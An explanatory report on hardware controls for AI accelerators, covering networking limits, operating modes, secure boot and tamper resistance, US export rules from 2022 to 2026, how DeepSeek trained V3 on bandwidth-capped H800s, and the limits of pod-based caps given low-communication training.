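# Networking limits, operating modes and tamper resistance in AI chips

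## How AI chips are connected and controlled, and what evasion means

Researchers and policy analysts have proposed networking limits and operating modes as controls for AI chips, the processors that perform AI computations in data centres. A networking limit restricts which other chips a chip can exchange data with at high speed. An operating mode is a state that sets what the chip may run or how fast, such as full speed, reduced speed or off. Either control would keep working after the sale, in a building that neither the manufacturer nor a regulator runs. The building's owner has physical access to the chip and may have good reason to remove the control, so the proposals also depend on tamper resistance, which makes a chip hard to open or alter.

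Much of this work grew out of American export controls, which since October 2022 have restricted sales of the most capable chips to China. Some proposals are meant instead for governments that have agreed on rules for AI and want to check one another's compliance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why either effort would start with chips rather than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies make the best ones, whereas data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy.

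### Why accelerators need fast links

Engineers also call AI chips accelerators. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), and the American company Nvidia leads that market.

A large AI model is a list of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, which are set by training. During training, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and software works out how each parameter should change to improve those predictions. This list of changes is called the gradient. The software applies the changes and moves on to the next batch. A single accelerator lacks the memory and speed to train a leading model. O’Gara and colleagues give the example of a frontier developer using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, an accelerator from 2022.

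Those accelerators must exchange results throughout training rather than only at the end. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and works on its own batch, and all the groups average their gradients before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the groups must exchange 200 gigabytes of gradients at every step. Tensor parallelism demands even more communication because it divides a single matrix multiplication among several chips, which then swap partial results several times in every layer of the model. Chips do no useful work while they wait for data, and an idle cluster costs nearly as much as a busy one.

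Data centres therefore have two networks of very different speeds. Inside a server or rack, accelerators exchange data over short dedicated links, which in Nvidia's case go by the name NVLink. By the company's specifications, NVLink joins eight H100s in a server and carries 450 gigabytes a second (GB/s) each way for each chip. In the later Blackwell generation it joins 72 accelerators in a rack, at 900 GB/s each way. Between racks the data crosses a more conventional network, InfiniBand or Ethernet. An H100 typically gets a 400-gigabit connection there, which is 50 GB/s each way, and the Blackwell Ultra gets 800 gigabits, or 100 GB/s. For Rubin, the generation that Nvidia announced for the second half of 2026, both kinds of link double in speed again. So the fast links have stayed about nine times as fast as the network through three generations. (Anyone comparing such figures should watch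 the units. Nvidia usually quotes NVLink in bytes and adds the two directions together, while network vendors quote bits in one direction. Muddling the two conventions gives an error of up to sixteenfold.)

Moving 200 gigabytes takes under half a second at 450 GB/s and four seconds at 50 GB/s. Engineers reduce the effect of this difference by splitting the load among many chips, sending data while the next calculation runs, and trying to keep tensor parallelism inside the rack. A networking limit would widen the gap by leaving a group of chips its fast links but slowing its connection to everything outside. How well that would work depends on the minimum communication a training run needs, which is falling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites startups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though models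 of that size are far smaller than frontier models.

### What a chip checks when it starts

An accelerator runs firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages its hardware. A limit on networking or speed may well sit in firmware, and an owner who could load any firmware could load a version without the limit. Chipmakers have already developed a defence against this for other reasons.

The root of trust is the set of keys and circuits from which all of the chip's other security checks start. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and puts the matching public key into the chip. Before releasing a version of the firmware, the manufacturer uses the private key to compute a signature over the file. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key, and changing a single bit of the file makes the signature invalid. In a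 procedure called secure boot, the chip powers on and first runs a small program fixed in its silicon. This program checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the next one, and so on.

A valid signature proves where firmware came from but not that it is free of flaws, so an old version with a known vulnerability still passes the signature check. To keep owners from going back to such a version, the chip needs a record that nobody can reverse. Designers often use one-time fuses for this, microscopic elements that an electric current alters permanently. An update can blow a fuse to mark every version below a certain number as unacceptable. The manufacturer can also blow fuses in the factory to give each chip its own identity and secret keys. *Lightweight Threat Model*, from the open-source root-of-trust project OpenTitan,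 lists anti-rollback counters of this sort, private keys and unique identifiers among the things a design has to protect.

Secure boot happens inside the chip, and attestation lets someone elsewhere learn the result. The chip uses its own private key to sign a report of its identity and the state of its firmware, and the distant party checks the signature. Ansari, following a January 2024 RAND report, describes the sequence on the H100, from the keys that Nvidia fuses onto the chip during manufacture, through secure boot, to attestation reports that a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor verifies. A TEE is an isolated part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner.

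All of this depends on the secrecy of the chip's private key and the honesty of whoever put it there. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research group Flashbots, examines whether an inspector could tell from the chip itself that an embedded key is trustworthy. An American regulator can probably accept not knowing this if an American manufacturer installs a limit at its request, but a foreign government that had to rely on the same chips might not.

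### Reporting on use and limiting it

Features like these are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) when they serve a policy. A HEM is a feature of a chip or its attached hardware that reports on or limits how people use the chip. HEMs are common outside AI. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and video games that rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. It also mentions a notorious failure, the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip of the 1990s, which had a built-in back door that officials could use to access private data. In a data centre, the mechanism can be in the accelerator or in other hardware, such as network cards and switches, according to O'Gara and colleagues.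 They add that some mechanisms would require only a change to firmware or drivers.

A reporting mechanism gives an outsider information about the chip, such as its location or how much computation it has done, and people decide how to respond. A limiting mechanism acts on the chip directly. It might slow the links to chips outside an approved group, or it might require an operating licence. The licence is a signed digital permission that expires, and the chip slows down or stops without it. Authors use different terms for these two types of mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues call them visibility and enforcement, while Ansari, who sorts 20 mechanisms, divides reporting into monitoring (seeing what a chip is doing) and verification (proving a claim about it).

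The choice makes a large difference to the hardware, as location checks show. In an example from CNAS, a server in Australia sends a signal to a chip in Indonesia, which signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between them. If that maximum is less than the distance from Australia to China, the chip is not in China. The chip only has to keep a key secret and sign with it. If the chip instead sends the signal, times the reply, and slows itself down whenever it cannot prove that it is outside a restricted region, CNAS expects it to need much greater security. That seems right, because a regulator who gets a suspiciously late reply can assume the worst, as O’Gara and colleagues note, and send someone to look, while a limit inside the chip has to work without anyone monitoring it.

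### Control evasion and the three settings

Control evasion means that whoever holds the chip removes or bypasses a limit. Removing a limit disables it, while bypassing it leaves it working but gets the forbidden result another way. For instance, someone could spread one training run over several groups of chips that each stay within their own limit. Tamper resistance does not help against this kind of bypass, which only a better-chosen limit can prevent.

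The holder of a chip may not be its buyer. The think tank CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Smuggling alone is not control evasion, because it leaves the chip unchanged. But any limit built into a smuggled chip would still work when it arrived, and the new holder would have to remove it. The evader also need not be an enemy in any larger sense. CNAS's main report on the subject, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to circumvent a mechanism, and its example is a company trying to evade regulations.

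The January 2024 report distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being caught, and O'Gara and colleagues reproduce its definitions. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to hide what they are doing. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very significant resources and do not care who finds out.

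CNAS also outlines stages for the hardware, starting with firmware updates in the short term, then tamper-evident devices (on which any tampering leaves a lasting mark) with occasional inspections, and eventually full tamper-proofing. These stages can be matched to the settings. A cloud company with shareholders and a legal department might try a software trick but is unlikely to take its own chips to a laboratory, so a limit in signed firmware, backed by secure boot, is probably enough. Covert attackers will pay for laboratory work, so the hardware has to make physical tampering expensive or leave evidence of it, and that evidence is useful only if somebody inspects the chips.

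Evidence of tampering is of little use against an attacker who isn't trying to hide. The chip has to withstand the attack by itself or, when someone breaks in, erase something it needs to run, such as its keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so a defender has to stop every attempt. If that one success exposes a flaw shared by every chip of the same design, repair may be impractical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

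Ansari instead divides attackers by identity, into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states. For firms and non-state groups, the aim is to make evasion cost more than compliance. For states, the aim is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as with international inspections of nuclear sites, because a state laboratory can defeat individual chips but could not economically do this to thousands of them one by one.

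This works for a state that has signed an agreement and wants to look compliant. It works much less well for a state that has bought smuggled chips and never agreed to anything, which is the case export controls mostly address. Ansari's point about cost still partly applies there, since a large cluster needs a great many chips, but the evidence does not deter such a state. The same government can attack covertly under a treaty and openly outside it, so the CNAS division of attackers by fear of discovery is probably the better guide to what the hardware must do.

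### Why commercial chips are weak against their owners

Nvidia did not design the H100's protections to withstand a hostile owner. A company white paper from July 2023, quoted by CNAS, lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope for the H100's generation of chips. According to the RAND report that Ansari draws on, the features serve cloud computing, where several customers share the same machines, and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

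The omission was reasonable because chip security has mostly existed to protect users. O'Gara and colleagues list the usual threats as attackers who infer secret information, take over a running program or steal intellectual property. A customer who rents an accelerator in the cloud worries about other customers, and perhaps about the cloud company's own software. The machine is in a guarded building, and the company that bought it has nothing to gain by cutting it open. Physical protection against the owner would raise the price and make repairs harder, and customers would probably not ask for it. But when a chip limits how it can be used, the likely attacker is the user, who has the chip, unlimited time and, if well funded, plenty of spare chips to ruin while learning.

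In practice, TEEs protect data mainly from the machine owner's software, although they are supposed to protect it even from the owner. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) states that current TEEs of the kind blockchain applications use, such as Intel's, are not secure against physical attacks and assume an honest manufacturer. Some smartphone TEEs do aim to resist certain physical attacks, and attackers have targeted those too.

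Bank cards and SIM cards are closer to what a limit on AI chips would need, because the issuer hands them to people who might profit from the key inside. But the experience with these cards is hard to apply to AI chips. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape through whatever housing surrounds it. Firmware-based limits avoid that problem and could arrive soonest, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that they could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure.

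Anyone who proposes to limit an AI chip must therefore say what the chip may connect to, how it may run, and who can alter it.

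## Export chips sold with slower links

Slower links between chips have already been tried on a large scale. From late 2022 to late 2023, Nvidia sold AI chips in China with links it had slowed to comply with an American export rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek used these chips to train a leading model.

### The 2022 rule and the chips that fitted under it

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on October 7, 2022. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met both of two tests. First, the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to reach 4,800. (Accelerators can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so the score is about the same either way.) Second, the chip's connections, other than those to memory, had to carry at least 600 GB/s together, counting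 both directions.

Nvidia's A100, its leading accelerator from 2020, scores 4,992 on the first test and has NVLink connections of exactly 600 GB/s. Officials seem to have drawn the thresholds around it. A chip that stayed under either threshold needed no licence under this rule, so Nvidia could leave the chip's arithmetic speed unchanged and slow the links. It did this to the A100 to make the A800, and then to the H100 to make the H800. DeepSeek, a customer, confirms in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that the H800 has less NVLink bandwidth than the H100. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for training AI.

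| Chip | Processing score | NVLink, both directions | NVLink, each way | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 300 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | No |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | No |

The rule did not specify which links had to be slow. Nvidia slowed NVLink, and buyers could still connect each chip to the network between servers at the usual 50 GB/s each way. NVLink on an H800 is therefore only four times as fast as that network, compared with nine times on an H100. The networking limits that researchers have proposed since would widen this gap instead of narrowing it.

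### Why the link test disappeared

A year later BIS dropped the link test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it had restricted. Companies had also complained that the processing score was ambiguous, because the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", and one had asked how to calculate the transfer rate. (BIS replied that it "retains this parameter", but the revised thresholds contain no transfer rate.)

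The new rule uses two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the old score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is the basic step in multiplying matrices. The factor of two is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, excluding any silicon made with older, flat transistors.

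The H800 peaks at about 494.5 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second, which a data sheet would list as 989 trillion operations. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is 19.4.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls in the strictest tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H800's TPP is at least three times the first threshold, and the A800's is just above it. Both chips had always had enough processing power to need a licence, so removing the link test seems to have been enough to catch them. Officials, however, told reporters that the density threshold would capture both chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

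BIS used the density threshold to stop buyers from assembling the power of a restricted chip out of many small ones. If a manufacturer divided the H800 into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still need a licence. In the same document, BIS asked the industry for technical solutions that would keep exported chips out of very large clusters.

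A lower tier covers weaker data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. In both cases, the density must be below 5.92. Exporters could send these chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for any objection.

### The H20 and the turn to memory

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which puts it just outside both tiers. Because the rules no longer tested link speed, Nvidia could give it the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink. The H20 therefore had faster links than the chip Chinese buyers could get before, but a slower processor.

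The H20 was good at inference, which the control thresholds did not measure. Inference means running a model that has already been trained. IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that the chip was not particularly fast at training but was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. To generate each piece of text, an accelerator has to read the model's parameters from its memory, so memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, roughly 20 percent higher than the H100's, which is about 3,350 GB/s. IFP argued that inference had become part of developing models as well as using them, because developers generate training data with it and need it for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It recommended adding memory bandwidth to the thresholds.

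Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had objected to H20 exports under a separate rule on supercomputers. The government relented that summer, but Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in the chip.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a memory bandwidth threshold to relax the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS now reviews applications to export these chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must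 test samples before export. The exporter must report the chip's interconnect bandwidth and the laboratory must be able to check it, but the rule does not limit that bandwidth.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H800, so a Chinese company with a licence can buy the processing power that BIS banned in 2023, with faster memory than the H800 and links more than twice as fast.

It is unclear how many companies will do so. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s, but also describes reports that Beijing is limiting imports to protect its own chipmakers. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), House records show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked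 "Approved, not shipped".

The latest change, in November 2026, restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and adds licence requirements for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

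### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the work in unusual detail. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model sends each token (a word or part of one) to only eight of them, plus one expert that handles every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion parameters per token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic.

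The design also creates a lot of traffic. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each chip had to send tokens to the chips holding the right experts and then collect the results. Communication took about as long as computation, so if the chips had alternated between the two, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

The engineers' main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe, which has a chip compute on one batch of data while it exchanges data for another. Most of the communication therefore added no delay, though each chip had to store two copies of its share of the parameters. The engineers also limited each token to four servers, because a token crosses the slower network once for each server it visits. NVLink then carries it to the right chips within the server. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers halved that part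 of the traffic. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, which requires heavy traffic between chips, throughout training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this choice to the limited NVLink bandwidth.

An H800 has 132 blocks of computing circuits, called streaming multiprocessors. DeepSeek set aside 20 of them to handle all this communication.

DeepSeek-V3's whole training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. This much-quoted figure excludes earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o.

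### What the cap cost, and what one case can show

Efficiency figures give some support to the view that bandwidth caps do not work. Zhao and colleagues report that training DeepSeek's V3 used 43.7 percent of the H800's peak 16-bit performance. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on H100s with full-speed links. The comparison overstates V3's efficiency, because V3 did most of its multiplication at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high. Even so, there is no sign that the slower links severely hampered training.

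The 20 reserved multiprocessors are 15 percent of the chip, and 15 percent of the training run is about 420,000 chip-hours, or less than $900,000. That is a rough estimate of what reserving them cost, but the cap can explain only part of it, because the same circuits also handled traffic between servers, which the cap did not limit. The four-server rule was also mainly a response to the network between servers. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek gave each server eight 400-gigabit network cards to compensate for the slow NVLink, but one such card per chip is normal for H100s too. So a good part of what looks like adaptation to export controls is probably what any team would do with a model of this kind. The clearest effect of the cap itself is the loss of tensor parallelism. The cap also took up engineers' time, which the chip-hours don't include and which a less skilled company might have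 needed much more of.

Nobody trained V3 on H100s for comparison, so how much the cap slowed training is unknown. The cap was also mild. It cut NVLink bandwidth by a little more than half, and DeepSeek's cluster had only 2,048 chips when other companies were building clusters of tens of thousands. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster smaller. The number of chips seems to have troubled the company more than the speed of their links. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

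Slow links may also hinder inference more than they did training. For a model like V3 with its experts spread over many chips, Zhao and colleagues calculate a maximum of 67 tokens a second for each user if the chips communicate at 50 GB/s, and about 1,200 at 900 GB/s, the speed inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. These maximums are theoretical, and nobody has reached them in practice. But if inference is now as important to developing models as IFP argues, a cap that denied a developer fast links across a large group of chips could hinder it more today than the H800's cap hindered DeepSeek in 2024.

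The case is therefore good evidence that modestly slowing the links inside a server is ineffective against a capable team. DeepSeek never faced a severe cut to the links between groups of chips, so the case is weak evidence about that kind of limit. Better tamper resistance would have made no difference, because DeepSeek left the limit on its chips in place and designed its software around it.

### Limits fixed at the factory

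Nvidia set the H800's link speed before the chip left the factory, and neither Nvidia nor BIS could change it afterwards. H800s were on sale for nearly seven months, by IFP's count, before the 2023 rule stopped sales. The rule couldn't affect those already in China, and DeepSeek trained V3 on them the following year. A fixed cap also applies to all buyers alike, so a hospital with eight chips gets the same slow links as a military laboratory with eight thousand.

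A fixed cap is simple because it needs no licence server or contact with the manufacturer, and a laboratory can measure the link speed before the chip ships. If the manufacturer imposes the cap by disabling circuits with a setting, an owner might be able to restore them, but an owner cannot switch on circuits that were left out of the chip.

An adjustable limit could be tightened when a rule changes or loosened for a buyer the regulator trusts. Bills such as the Chip Security Act are also meant to create controls that keep working after a sale. But a chip that accepts instructions to change its limit has to distinguish genuine instructions from forged ones, which gives the chip's owner a reason to attack the keys it uses to do so.

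## Fast links only within an approved group of chips

The H800's cap slowed the links inside a server but did not limit the network between servers. Most later proposals would instead let chips within a group, called a pod, exchange data at full speed, and would slow data that crosses the pod's boundary. A buyer could then run models and train small ones, but could not join thousands of chips to train a leading one.

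### The 2023 request for comment

This idea appeared in the preamble to the October 2023 rule that abolished the link test. In the second of seven questions to the public, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of restricted chips to train large models "with capabilities of concern". BIS could exempt chips with a suitable limit from the licence requirement.

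BIS gave the example of a product containing a set of up to, say, 256 accelerators, together with their processors and network cards. Links inside the set would be fast, but traffic across its boundary would be limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The devices would identify themselves to one another with cryptographic signatures, and each would hold its private key in a tamperproof root of trust. BIS wanted proposals that would be hard to circumvent. It also asked how long they would take to reach the market, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy the chips.

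The network connections of 256 H100s usually carry 50 GB/s each, or 12,800 GB/s in total. The wording suggests that the 1 GB/s cap covers the whole set, which would cut outside bandwidth by a factor of 12,800. If each chip gets its own 1 GB/s, the factor is only 50. Capping one direction is probably enough, because pods that average their results have to send about as much as they receive. A cap on outgoing traffic alone would still let an owner load a model or a dataset at full speed.

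The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members earn more than 99 percent of American chip revenue, answered in one paragraph and proposed no design. It warned that customers would avoid American chips with such features because of concerns about privacy or US government monitoring. It also doubted that anyone could track semiconductors this way, since the industry ships over a trillion of them a year. This second objection is weak. High-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips made in 2023, according to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite. That is fewer than 2.5 million in a trillion, and a pod limit does not need to track any of them. The warning about customers has held up better, since Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about back doors in the H20 even though it had no pod limit.

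CNAS (2024) later recommended a similar bargain, in which the Commerce Department would define a set of security features and exempt exported chips with those features from new restrictions. But when BIS relaxed its controls in January 2026, it relied on laboratory tests and sales quotas and did not ask for a networking limit.

### How a Fixed Set would work

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published their version, called Fixed Set, in January 2024. Kulp also co-wrote the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which outlines the scheme.

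Whoever assembles the pod decides which chips belong to it and authorises each one to connect only with the others. The chips then need a way to recognise one another, such as the signatures in BIS's example. Typically, one chip sends another a new random number. The second chip signs the number with its private key, and the first checks the signature against the public keys of the pod's members. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old reply won't pass the check.

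Chips that pass the check get fast links, and everything else gets a very slow connection. Enforcing the slow connection would require new hardware. Ansari notes that NVLink already gives H100s fast links within a group, but that nothing yet restricts traffic outside the group.

The chips would also check for unauthorised changes, and a chip that detected altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod would stop working. The whole scheme depends on the root of trust, because anyone who defeated it could enlarge the pod.

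It is less clear what happens when a chip breaks. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, and attributed more than half to GPU problems. At that rate, a pod of 256 would have about four GPU problems in the same period, though not all would require a new chip. If nobody can add chips to the set, the pod shrinks with every permanent failure. Allowing replacements means the set is no longer fixed and gives attackers a reason to target the procedure for admitting spares. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question.

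### A cap that a regulator can change

Fixed Set is one of two approaches that O'Gara and colleagues call "verifiable cluster configuration". The term covers reporting which chips are connected as well as limiting which chips can connect. A regulator checking a developer's claim about the computation in a training run has to know which chips took part, because the developer could otherwise report accurately on some chips and leave out the rest. A mechanism that reliably listed the connected chips would solve this problem without restricting anyone.

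The other approach is an adjustable cap on the number of chips with which each chip may communicate. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can authorise an increase. Each chip can prove its identity cryptographically, and it checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. It also checks the cap periodically, and if the cap has fallen, it limits or shuts down its links.

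A regulator could therefore change the limit after the sale, which the H800's fixed cap did not allow. Repairs should also be easier than in a Fixed Set, since the cap limits the number of chips without specifying which ones. But O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether engineers can build flexible caps that even "moderately resourced actors" could not easily bypass.

### Chip, network card or switch

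A pod limit could sit in several places, and each has a different weakness.

| Place | What it can observe | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management software | The whole cluster | Already exists | The owner controls it |
| Accelerator | Its own links | Stays with the chip after resale | Requires a new chip design |
| Network card | Traffic to and from one server | Works with chips already sold | The owner can replace it |
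| Switch | Traffic of the devices connected to it | Covers many chips at once | The owner can replace it, and other work may share it |

Management software shows operators in detail how a cluster is connected. O'Gara and colleagues say it is probably the easiest solution when the owner cooperates, but doubt that it could enforce a limit without being cheap to tamper with. Data centres also mix equipment from different suppliers, each with its own software.

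Hardware is harder to alter, but a network card or switch has information only about the devices directly connected to it, so it cannot determine how large the cluster is. Fixed Set partly avoids this problem because a chip only needs to check whether the device at the other end of a link belongs to its pod. The designer still has to cover every route by which data can leave the chip, including the connection to the server's main processor. Another option is to encrypt the links so that chips without the right key cannot take part.

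Network cards and switches are the quickest place to start, since traffic between servers already passes through them. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) mentions a prototype by Amodo that uses programmable network cards to limit traffic at the level of a single server tray. But an owner can buy other cards, so this kind of limit suits an owner who wants to prove compliance and accepts inspections. It would do little about smuggled chips, which need a limit that travels with them.

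Ansari makes the same division in his ratings. He rates limits on outside infrastructure "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. He rates limits in the chip itself "speculative", the lowest of his four grades, meaning that they have no clear path to implementation. The limits on outside infrastructure could therefore arrive soonest, but a hostile owner could also remove them most easily.

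Pod limits have another weakness, wherever they are implemented. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised a small number of devices might be able to connect pods that are supposed to be separate. With many other mechanisms, the attacker would have to alter every chip. For pod limits, this weakens the argument that a state could defeat individual chips but not thousands of them.

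### What a slow boundary costs a training run

Suppose that several pods train a model with 70 billion parameters by data parallelism. At two bytes per parameter, each pod has 140 GB of gradients to share. The usual method is ring averaging, in which the software arranges the participants in a circle and cuts the gradient into as many pieces as there are participants. The pieces go round twice. On the first circuit, each participant adds its own numbers to the piece it receives and passes the piece on. On the second, the finished sums travel round until everyone has all of them. With *n* participants, each one sends

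2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × 140 GB,

which is close to 280 GB once there are more than a few participants. Sending that much takes 0.6 seconds at 450 GB/s, 5.6 seconds at 50 GB/s and 280 seconds at 1 GB/s.

The exchange would take much longer than the arithmetic. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token, so a pod that processes a million tokens between exchanges would perform 4.2 × 10^17 operations. A pod of 256 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would finish these in about 4 seconds, then wait 280 seconds for the exchange. Training would be nearly 70 times slower, and a 90-day run would take about 17 years.

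The example assumes that links reach their rated speed, that messages have no start-up delay and that the chips do nothing else during the exchange. It also treats each pod as having a single link. In a real cluster the chips would divide the gradient among themselves, and 256 ordinary network connections working together could send 280 GB in about 0.02 seconds. Dividing the gradient does not help when one cap covers the whole pod, but if each chip had its own 1 GB/s, the exchange would take only about a second. A regulation would therefore have to state whether its cap applies to each chip or to the whole pod.

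A pod can also train a model by itself, with no outside communication at all. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation 256 of them perform, in 90 days,

256 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^23 operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The pod would reach 8 percent of that threshold in 90 days and all of it in just over three years. For comparison, the chip-hours that DeepSeek spent on V3 would occupy 256 chips for about 15 months.

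This calculation assumes that nothing breaks, and it applies only to the H100. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, is more than twice as fast at 16-bit arithmetic and twice as fast again at 8 bits. At the same utilisation, 256 B200s using 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10^25 operations in about eight months. A limit defined as a number of chips therefore becomes looser with every generation, unless the regulator keeps reducing the number. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, because the computation used for frontier training has been doubling about every six months.

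### Training that communicates rarely

Pods do not have to exchange gradients at every step, although the first example assumed they do. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 or 500 steps, and then the groups average their accumulated changes. Total traffic falls roughly in proportion to the number of steps between exchanges.

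This is the main objection to pod limits. Ansari quotes a warning that the limits' long-term usefulness is "increasingly questionable" because of such methods. O'Gara and colleagues expect the methods to weaken cluster limits more than they weaken location checks or operating licences. Leading developers want to train across several sites for their own reasons, so they will pay for the research even if nobody is trying to evade controls.

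DeepMind's first experiments used models of up to 400 million parameters. In November 2024 the startup Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents. Training used 36 to 41 percent of the chips' peak speed, only slightly less than for Llama 3.1 in a conventional cluster. The slow links therefore wasted little computing time, although this measure does not show whether the model learned less from each operation.

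Later projects trained larger models. DiLoCoX, published in June 2025, trained a model with 107 billion parameters over links of one gigabit a second (0.125 GB/s) and reported a speed 357 times that of ordinary averaging over the same links. This was a test of the method, not a complete training run, and the comparison does not show how much slower it was than training on a fast network. The largest complete run over ordinary internet connections published by March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

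By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about 60 percent of what a single pod of 256 H100s could do in 90 days, and a twentieth of the EU threshold. These runs show that developers can spread a pod's worth of training across the internet, but not yet that they can do so for the much larger runs that a pod limit is supposed to prevent. However, INTELLECT-1 took only about 6 × 10^22 operations, so the largest such run grew eightfold in less than a year and a half. Designers of chips that will still be in use in 2032 should probably not assume that those larger runs will stay out of reach.

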